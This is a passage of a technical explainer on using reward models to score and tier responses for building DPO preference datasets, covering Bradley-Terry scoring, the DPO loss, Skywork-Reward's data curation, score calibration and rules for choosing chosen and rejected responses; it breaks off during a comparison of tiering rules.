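# Using a reward model to sort responses into quality tiers for preference datasets

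## Preference pairs, reward models and why one labels data for the other

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use thousands of these pairs late in training to shift a language model's answers towards the kind people like. At first, people read both responses and picked the better one. Many dataset builders now use a reward model to pick instead. This is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, and it is trained to score responses higher when people prefer them. Some builders also divide the scores into quality tiers to study what a language model learns from better or worse data.

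This arrangement contains a loop, because a reward model learns from preference pairs and then labels new ones. A language model then trains on the new pairs.

### From comparisons to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that it is often easier to collect people's relative judgments of answers than to collect expert answers. A single comparison yields very little, though: A beat B, with no hint of by how much. The Bradley-Terry model gets numbers out of a large pile of such results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, Ernst Zermelo had studied the same idea in the 1920s, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on an equivalent formula. The assumption is that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For two responses A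 and B to the same prompt, with strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. The weaker response can still win, which suits human judges, who disagree. The model still makes a fairly strong assumption about people, because it places all the responses to a prompt on a single scale and so cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

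To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and add a layer on top that outputs one number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the score and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of human-labelled pairs. If the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, that pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it gets them the wrong way round by 2 points, the pair adds 2.13. After enough pairs the network can score a response that no person has ever compared with anything, and automatic labelling depends on exactly that ability.

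Developers used reward models in reinforcement learning before using them to label preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model rates them, and reinforcement learning updates the language model so that its answers get higher ratings.

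### What DPO takes from a pair

Reinforcement learning makes this recipe demanding, because the developer has to train several networks and keep sampling new text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

Their derivation starts from the goal that the reinforcement learning was pursuing anyway: make the average reward $r(x,y)$ high, but pay a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the model one started with. That starting model is the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best possible solution has a known form,

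$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is very expensive to estimate. But it has the same value for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model only ever uses the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

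$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
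- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. This model stays fixed.
- $h(y)$ compares the two probabilities. It is above zero when training has made response $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and below zero when training has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the trained one back. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put common values between 0.03 and 0.1.
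- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The effect is stronger for pairs that the model being trained still ranks in the wrong order.

The formula contains no reward-model score. Suppose a reward model scores one chosen response 0.1 points above its rival and another 6 points above. At the first training step, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero, and each pair adds 0.69 to the loss and gets a weight of one half. The weights differ later, but they depend on the language model's own probabilities, not the reward model's scores. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a popular variant that sets a minimum margin between the two responses, but the margin is one constant for the whole dataset.

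The scores do all their work earlier, when they settle which responses enter the dataset and on which side. Pan and colleagues have a theorem that makes this precise. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$, then the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

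Training makes a response more likely when it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The scores affect training only by determining which responses are chosen and which are rejected, so doubling every score would produce the same model as long as those labels stayed the same. For the same reason, nothing in the training data distinguishes a pair that the scorer ranked backwards from a correct one.

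### Why builders stopped asking people

DPO removed the reward model from training, but dataset builders then brought it back one step earlier, to label preference pairs. The obvious reason is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that labelling one pair of summaries costs \$0.06 with a language model and \$0.67 with a human annotator, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the automatic labelling. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts the cost of labelling nine responses to one prompt at about ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about ¥150 with people. Lambert's more recent figures are a dollar or more for a human label and under a cent for an AI label. These prices are for an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare or grade responses. A reward model that outputs a single number also saves the computation needed to generate a written verdict.

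Scores also scale better than comparisons. Five responses to a prompt make 10 possible pairs, but 200 make 19,900. A reward model can rank all 200 with only 200 scores, in minutes or hours, while a team of annotators would need far longer.

Money and speed alone might not have been enough reason to label with a reward model, but the source of the responses also matters. An on-policy response is sampled from the model about to be trained. Public datasets mostly hold responses from other models, so they may teach a model to choose between answers it would never have written. Rafailov and colleagues described sampling both responses from the reference model and asking people to label them, but acknowledged that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. Each new model makes the old responses off-policy, so someone has to pay people to label new ones.

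Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, gave an early example of using a reward model to label preference pairs. They trained a ranking model on human comparisons of other models' outputs, sampled 64 candidates per prompt from the model they wanted to improve, kept 8 by a procedure that favours high reward, and used the ranking model to label the resulting pairs. The ranking model compared two responses at a time, but they could get a single score for each response by comparing it with a fixed baseline. Although the ranking model agreed with held-out human labels on only 73% of summary pairs and 70% of assistant pairs, language models trained on its labels beat models trained directly on the human pairs, in evaluations that included human raters. The researchers argue that telling two responses apart is easier to learn than writing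 a good one, so it helps to learn the easier task first and use it to make data for the harder one.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that on-policy responses helped most when the starting model rarely produced the best responses. When the model already produced good responses often, offline training could do well enough. They also caution that a reward model scoring new responses was trained on older data, so its scores are untested on responses unlike any in that data.

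### From human ranking to automatic scoring

In 2022 human comparisons were still the standard source of labels, although developers already used reward models to filter text. Liu and colleagues report that Anthropic's assistant of that year and Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 both relied on sampling a batch of responses and keeping those with the highest reward. Also in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI gave part of the labelling to a language model, which compared responses using a written set of principles. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this kind of AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI does. Results on summarization and dialogue suggest that AI feedback can match human feedback. The review identifies the effect of the AI's bias on the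 model trained with its feedback as one of the key questions.

DPO appeared in 2023 with human labels, and within months Liu and colleagues were generating the labels automatically. By 2024, Meng and colleagues were using freshly sampled, model-scored pairs as one of their standard test conditions. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline "without human annotations" that had gained popularity as strong reward models became available. That phrase applies only to the new pairs, because most reward models still depend, directly or indirectly, on people's preferences.

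### One prompt, start to finish

In the settings of Meng and colleagues, the model to be trained answers a prompt such as "Why does bread go stale?" five times, at a sampling temperature of 0.8 so that the answers vary. A scorer might give the answers 2.1, 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.8 (made-up numbers). The dataset builder keeps the top answer as the chosen response and the bottom one as the rejected response, a gap of 3.9 points, and drops the other three. The prompt and the two responses go into the dataset in a fixed order. The builder repeats this for every prompt and runs DPO on the result. Studies of quality tiers change the selection step by keeping the middle answers too, giving each answer a tier, and pairing the answers in other combinations.

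### What "oracle" means

In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers some kind of question correctly. Here the word means a scorer whose scores a study accepts as the truth about quality without checking them. Pan and colleagues use Skywork-Reward, a publicly available reward model, "as an oracle to assign quality scores", but they also say that the scores "serve as a proxy for data quality". Since a proxy can be wrong, "oracle" is best read as describing how a study uses a scorer, without implying that the scorer is accurate. Meng and colleagues first used a ranking model called PairRM in this role, then tried a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. The language models they trained with ArmoRM were significantly better, which suggests that the two scorers were not equally reliable, even though both were used as oracles.

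### AlpacaEval 2

To find out whether one set of pairs is better than another, researchers train a model on each and compare the models. Most of the experiments on tiers and gaps make this comparison with AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 instructions. The trained model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the trained model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities across all instructions, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%.

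The judge has a weakness for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta \text{length}}{\text{s.d.}}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

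The symbols in this formula belong to the regression and are unrelated to the parameters of a reward model or of DPO. The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline, $\Delta\text{length}$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $\gamma_x$ measures how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the average. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same concise and detailed prompts.

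The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Because those models were quite different from one another, the result gives less reason to trust a difference of one or two points between two versions of the same model, and many comparisons of preference data depend on differences of about that size.

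The whole procedure has a much larger effect than that. Meng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on pairs built as in the bread example, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3%. The rate for Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 17.1% to 26.8%.

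## What a reward model's score means

In the bread example, the best answer scored 2.1 and the worst −1.8. A reward model learns from preference pairs to produce such scores, so their meaning depends on whose preferences the pairs record and on the training loss. Skywork-Reward, which Pan and colleagues used as their oracle, is a useful case because its developers published the training data as well as the models.

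### The first Skywork-Reward

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models from Skywork AI, part of Kunlun. (This is a different Liu from the one behind the rejection-sampling experiments.) One model starts from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and the other from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The team trained both on preference pairs, with two passes through the data.

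The pairs came from seven public datasets, four of them from the Magpie family. The seven datasets held about 378,000 pairs in total, which the team cut to 81,973.

| Dataset | Pairs kept | Source of the responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
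| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models, 8B to 405B | ArmoRM, another reward model |

The datasets define "better" differently. In HelpSteer2, the chosen response is the one that people rated more helpful. OffsetBias pairs good responses with rejected ones that look well-formed but contain specific errors, to reduce scorers' biases, such as favouring long answers. In WildGuardMix, which covers safety, a refusal is chosen when the prompt is harmful and rejected when the prompt is harmless. The trained network combines all these definitions into one number.

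The team also used an early version of its own model to select some of the data. Adding all the adversarial WildGuardMix pairs harmed the model's general judgement more than it helped with safety. So the team kept only the adversarial pairs that the early version ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere. This fix was sensible, but it excluded the pairs most likely to correct the model's mistakes about safety.

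The team trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They also tested seven alternatives, most of them designed to push the two scores further apart, and none did better overall. The plain loss averaged 93.8 on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and the closest alternative averaged 93.7.

While Liu and colleagues were writing their report, the maintainers of RewardBench warned that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie dataset might overlap with the test. They suspected that the 405B Llama model used to generate that dataset had been trained on the test prompts. Version 0.2 of the data leaves out the matching pairs from that dataset, which cut the number of overlapping prompts from 5,402 to 445 and left about 77,000 pairs. Both retrained models did slightly better overall, although removing test prompts from the training data would normally be expected to lower scores. Liu and colleagues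 suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs differ from the benchmark's, though they did not check this closely.

### ArmoRM's labels and a correction by hand

ArmoRM labeled nearly three quarters of the pairs. Magpie gave a chat model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, so the model wrote a plausible question and then answered it. ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses, as in the bread example. Skywork-Reward was therefore trained mostly on another reward model's labels, and a dataset builder who uses it to label new pairs also passes on ArmoRM's preferences, including any errors in its scoring.

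The team also used ArmoRM's scores to filter the pairs. They averaged the scores of the two responses in each pair, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. Half of the Magpie pairs they kept are about mathematics.

At this step, Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM often rated answers from the 8B Llama model higher than answers from the 70B models. They thought ArmoRM was probably biased, perhaps because the larger models' text was unlike its training data. To restore the order they expected, they subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B dataset and 0.05 from every score in the older 70B model's dataset. They say that the adjustment worked in practice and that they did not look for the best values.

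The subtraction changed each pair's chance of selection but not its label. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so they lost the same amount and the higher-scoring one stayed higher. The team deliberately shrank the datasets from the older models, and the final selection included only 42 of the roughly 98,000 pairs in the 8B dataset.

The team may well have been right that the 70B answers were better, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because each model had written its own questions. ArmoRM was scoring answers to different questions, so easier questions could also have raised the 8B scores. The team trusted ArmoRM to rank answers to one prompt but overruled it when it ranked whole datasets, so they were not treating it as an oracle in the strict sense.

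### Skywork-Reward-V2

A year later, the same group tried to fix the data on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They then trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs, again with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Language models wrote prompts or responses in more than 99% of the pool.

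People did the careful checking in the first stage. It started from version 0.2 of the old dataset and gathered about a million pairs over eight rounds. For each pair, language models first wrote down the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed and how to judge it. Human annotators then made the decision, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. Fewer than 20 people worked on this over about nine months, at an estimated \$0.10 to \$0.70 per pair.

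Each round went as follows:

1. The team trained a reward model on pairs that LLM judges had labelled, and tested it on the pairs that people had verified.
2. For each verified pair, they computed $p = \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, the probability the reward model gave to the human choice. They then fetched similar pairs from the unverified pool: eight if $p$ was 0.5 or less, and otherwise $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A verified pair with $p = 0.6$ brought in four new pairs, and one with $p = 0.9$ brought in one.
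3. Several LLM judges labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

So most of the new data came from areas where the reward model was wrong or unsure.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the pair. If not, LLM judges decided. The team also trained a "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it as a second filter. A pair passed this filter if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the judges or the best reward model. A reward model agrees with a label whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5.

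Agreement between scorers is good evidence only if the scorers make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing people a random sample of the pairs that each filter kept. People agreed with 69% of the labels kept by the old 8B Skywork-Reward, 72% of those kept by the old 27B model and 71% of those kept by the two together. Combining the two models didn't help, as one would expect when both were trained on the same pairs. People agreed with 86% of the labels kept by the new combination, which includes the gold model, but would still reverse about one in seven. The same problem applies to open scorers in general. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

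Most of the improvement seems to have come from human guidance. When the team repeated the eight rounds without human-labelled examples, the reward model's average benchmark score ended at 74.5 instead of 83.0.

The team acknowledges that this kind of cleaning has a drawback. Annotators followed a written guideline for each pair rather than simply giving their own preference. They started with the objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pairs they could not decide. When people relabelled the verified pairs without language-model tools, they reproduced 81% of the objective labels and 76% of the subjective ones. A high score from the new models therefore means something like "a well-equipped annotator following the guideline would prefer this". An ordinary user would often, but not always, prefer the same response.

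### Why zero has no meaning

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a constant $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt if they like. Then

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_w) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_l) + c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ changes neither the preference probabilities nor the loss, because the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Preference pairs therefore cannot determine $c(x)$, however many are collected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition and advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

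The five bread answers could just as well have scored ten points higher, from 12.1 down to 8.2. A negative score therefore doesn't mean an answer is bad, because zero doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. We also can't tell from the scores whether a bread answer at 2.1 is better than an answer about tax law at 0.5, because the tax answer might be an excellent response to a prompt whose scores are all lower.

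In practice the constants are not random, because one network produces all the scores and probably gives similar prompts similar constants. Some of the variation between prompts may also reflect real differences in how good the answers are, but the training data gives no way to separate those differences from the constants. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes both the constant and any real difference between a prompt the language model answered well and one it answered badly.

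Results in *InfAlign* (2024) suggest that the spread of a reward model's scores can differ between prompts, as well as their level. The paper used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, then compared each score with the response's rank among the 100. If scores meant the same thing for every prompt, a given score would always correspond to the same rank. For most prompts, the scores clearly departed from that pattern, and by different amounts. Ten prompts is a small sample, but if the spread does differ, subtracting each prompt's average score would not correct for it.

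A developer could try to give zero a meaning through the loss. One of the seven alternatives in the first Skywork-Reward study does so, by treating each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)) + \log(1 - \sigma(r(x,y_l)))\big]$$

This loss pushes the score of every chosen response above zero and the score of every rejected response below it, whatever the prompt. It did worst of the alternatives, averaging 87.6 against 93.8, and did especially badly on ordinary chat. A likely reason is that "chosen" only meant "better than the other one". The rejected answer to an easy question may be better than the chosen answer to a hard one, and this loss penalizes the network for scoring it higher.

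That result may not carry over to other data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes another training method that works with ordinary binary classifiers, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper credits it with beating the Bradley-Terry model when labels are noisy. Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so its scores can be any transformation of the true rewards that preserves their order. That is enough for a builder who keeps the top and bottom answers, but not for one who wants a gap of 4 to mean more than "larger than 3".

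### How much one point is worth

Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, but doubling every score changes it, because each prediction becomes more confident. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, a Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of a response's strength, so each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7. A lead of 1 point therefore gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and the 3.9-point gap between the best and worst bread answers gives 98%.

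These percentages are predictions, and a scorer is calibrated if they match people's actual choices. For example, people should prefer the higher-scored response in about 73% of all pairs with a gap of about 1. A scorer can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated. If it was right on only 80% of the pairs where it gave a 95% probability, its gaps would be far too large, even though it would make no more mistakes than a calibrated scorer with the same rankings.

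In principle, training pushes towards calibration. If people split 73 to 27 on some kind of pair, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss, provided the labels record that split. The Magpie pairs set the best of five answers against the worst by ArmoRM's score, and ArmoRM gives the same answer the same score every time, so those labels contain no human disagreement. At best, the gap reflects how predictable ArmoRM's choice is. Discarding the pairs that annotators could not decide, as in the second version, also removes many of the near-ties. Both practices give reason to suspect that the gaps overstate how far people would agree.

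There is some direct evidence. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each prompt comes with four responses, one of them correct. The researchers turned the four scores into probabilities that each response was the best, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items:

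$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

Their appendix prints the formula with raw scores where the exponentials should be, which would give impossible probabilities when scores are negative. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten bins by probability and measured the distance between each bin's average prediction and the share of its responses that were correct. The error is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

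Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee that a model's score gaps mean what the formula implies. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small slip can make an answer completely wrong. The test measures whether predictions made with, for example, 73% confidence are correct 73% of the time on a benchmark with right answers, not whether 73% of people would prefer a response.

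Anyone who needs accurate probabilities can fit a correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step wherever a decision depends on the scorer's confidence. A common choice is Platt scaling, which replaces $\sigma(\text{gap})$ with $\sigma(a \cdot \text{gap} + b)$. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0, a raw gap of 2 means 73%, not 88%. Fitting $a$ and $b$ requires pairs with trusted labels, and the fit holds only for responses similar to those in the pairs.

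The unit also varies between scorers. Another of the alternative losses for Skywork-Reward, the one that came within 0.1 of the plain loss on RewardBench, divides the gap by a fixed "temperature" before applying the logistic function. With a temperature of 2, a raw gap of 2 would give the same probability as a gap of 1 under the plain loss. Two scorers can therefore rank responses about equally well but produce gaps of very different sizes.

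### Scorers trained on ratings

ArmoRM is one of the reward models that learn from absolute ratings. In HelpSteer2, for example, each response has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A network can learn to predict these ratings directly, typically by minimising the squared error. This removes the free constant, because adding 10 to every prediction would leave the rankings unchanged but make the loss far worse.

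Scores from different prompts are then comparable in principle, to the extent that raters used the scale the same way for a poem and a tax question. They may not have, because it is hard to say what "very helpful" means without something to compare with. A model that rates several qualities must also combine the ratings into one score. ArmoRM does this with a second network that weights the qualities according to the prompt. A coding answer and a condolence letter may therefore get scores based on different mixtures of qualities, which makes the scores even harder to compare.

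The Skywork team converted HelpSteer2's ratings into pairs. If one response has a helpfulness rating of 4 and the other a 3, the first becomes the chosen response. Ratings of 4 and 0 produce the same kind of pair. The conversion keeps the order of the ratings but discards the distance between them, so training with the Bradley-Terry loss has to estimate that distance from many pairs.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) works out how accurate ratings lead to accurate preferences. Let $r$ be the predicted rating and $g$ the true one. For responses A and B, the error in the predicted preference probability is limited by the errors in the two ratings:

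$$\big|\sigma(r_A - r_B) - \sigma(g_A - g_B)\big| \;\le\; |r_A - g_A| + |r_B - g_B|$$

The logistic curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so the true limit is a quarter as large. If both ratings are within 0.2 of the truth, the probability is off by at most 10 percentage points. But a scorer could get every preference probability exactly right and still be off by 10 rating points on every response, because adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change the probabilities. The argument also assumes that people's preferences follow from rating differences through the logistic curve, with one rating point equal to one Bradley-Terry point. A rating scale doesn't guarantee this.

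The size of a point can differ greatly between reward models. On a Bradley-Terry scale, a 0.1-point lead raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%, which hardly matters. On ArmoRM's scale, subtracting 0.1 from the 8B model's scores was enough to move the peak of their distribution from above the 70B models' peaks to below them.

Some newer scorers try to combine the two approaches. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on real conversations between people and chatbots using ordinal regression, in which the network predicts probabilities for a series of ordered levels and the score is computed from them. This should help calibration in theory, but *WildReward* still applies Platt scaling before treating a gap between two scores as a measure of confidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution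 over possible scores. The chance of preferring A to B is then the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the difference between the two draws follows a logistic distribution. Unlike a single score, a distribution can show uncertainty about a particular response.

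## From scores to tiers

A reward model's scores put the responses to one prompt in order, but they don't come with labels such as "high" or "low". The dataset builder has to decide where one tier ends and the next begins, and two reasonable rules can put the same response in different tiers. The overall procedure is the same under most rules. For each prompt, the builder does the following:

1. Collect several responses. Together they form the candidate pool.
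2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Discard prompts that can't give a useful pair, such as those whose responses all have the same score.
4. Sort the remaining responses into tiers.
5. Take the chosen response from a higher tier and the rejected response from a lower one.

### The candidate pool

A builder can sample one model many times or gather single answers from many models. Meng and colleagues sampled one model five times per prompt, as in the bread example. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) took 16 samples per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model they were about to train. They used a sampling temperature of 1, while Meng and colleagues used 0.8. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often, so the answers usually vary more.

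A larger pool also widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores, even if the model and temperature stay the same. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of 5 responses then lies 1.16$\sigma$ above the mean on average, the best of 16 lies 1.77$\sigma$ above it, and the best of 200 lies 2.75$\sigma$ above it. The lowest scores lie equally far below the mean on average, so the expected gap grows from 2.3$\sigma$ to 3.5$\sigma$ to 5.5$\sigma$.

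Real scores follow this pattern only roughly. Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts and fitted normal curves, but they note that scores are often skewed or clustered. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some prompts have a tail of very low scores, so the worst response can be much further from the average than the best one is.

The spread can also shrink as a model improves. Wan and colleagues ran seven rounds of generating pairs and training a model on them, using a method that takes more samples when the scores vary more. The method tended to take fewer samples in later rounds, which suggests that the model's answers had become more alike in score.

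Pan and colleagues instead pooled responses from different sources. For UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with responses from several language models, they combined the four original responses to each prompt with two from a later version of the dataset and others from Mistral models. They built a similar pool from Open Assistant 2, a collection of human-written conversations, after dropping prompts with fewer than three responses. This left 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2.

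Mixing models adds a second source of variation. If every model contributes equally to the pool, the variance of the scores for a prompt is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among one model's own answers and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the models' average scores. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback data, the best responses score −0.93 on average and the worst −8.54, a gap of 7.6 points. They give no matching figure for a single-model pool, so it's unclear how much of that gap comes from the mixing.

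A wide spread makes it easier to fill five distinct tiers. But if one strong model wrote most of the "best" responses, the tier label also indicates which model wrote a response, and a language model trained on the pairs may learn that model's style along with its quality. A pool of responses from a single model mostly avoids this problem, but it contains only answers that the model could already write.

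As a compromise, Pan and colleagues also sampled eight responses from the model to be trained for 10% or 20% of the prompts, and kept the one with the highest score. They paired it with the existing chosen response, labeling the higher-scoring of the two as chosen and the other as rejected. They dropped the original rejected response, so each of these pairs compares the best response from one pool with the best from another.

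### Ties and discards

Many scorers run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can only represent multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16. Two similar answers can therefore easily get exactly the same score, which would be rare at full precision. A ranking rule then needs a way to break the tie, such as picking at random.

Wan and colleagues dropped a prompt only if all 16 of its responses had identical scores. This test is very lenient, because a prompt whose 16 scores all lie within 0.1 of each other would stay in the data even though its top and bottom responses are practically tied.

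### Six rules and two prompts

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Prompt A has five responses with scores of 12.1, 9.4, 8.8, 8.5 and −3.0, and prompt B has five with scores of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A has one clearly best response, three similar ones and one much worse one, while B's responses barely differ.

| Rule | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest of n | 12.1 against −3.0 | 1.2 against 0.6 |
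| Rank into five named tiers | Best 12.1, high 9.4, medium 8.8, low 8.5, worst −3.0 | Best 1.2, high 1.1, medium 0.9, low 0.8, worst 0.6 |
| Five equal-sized bins | One response per bin, as above | One response per bin, as above |
| Points set by mean and standard deviation | Only 12.1, 8.5 and −3.0 | Only 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 |
| One threshold for all prompts, set at 5 | Four above, one below | All five below |
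| Minimum gap of 1 | 7 of the 10 possible pairs | No pairs |

**Highest and lowest of n.** This rule gives one pair per prompt. The score gap is 15.1 for prompt A and 0.6 for prompt B, so under the Bradley-Terry model A's pair is almost certainly in the right order, while B's has a 65% chance of being so. DPO treats both pairs the same way. The rule assumes that the highest- and lowest-scoring responses are the best and worst. Khaki and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps the highest-scoring response but picks the rejected one at random from the rest. For prompt A, that would reject one of the three decent answers three times out of four.

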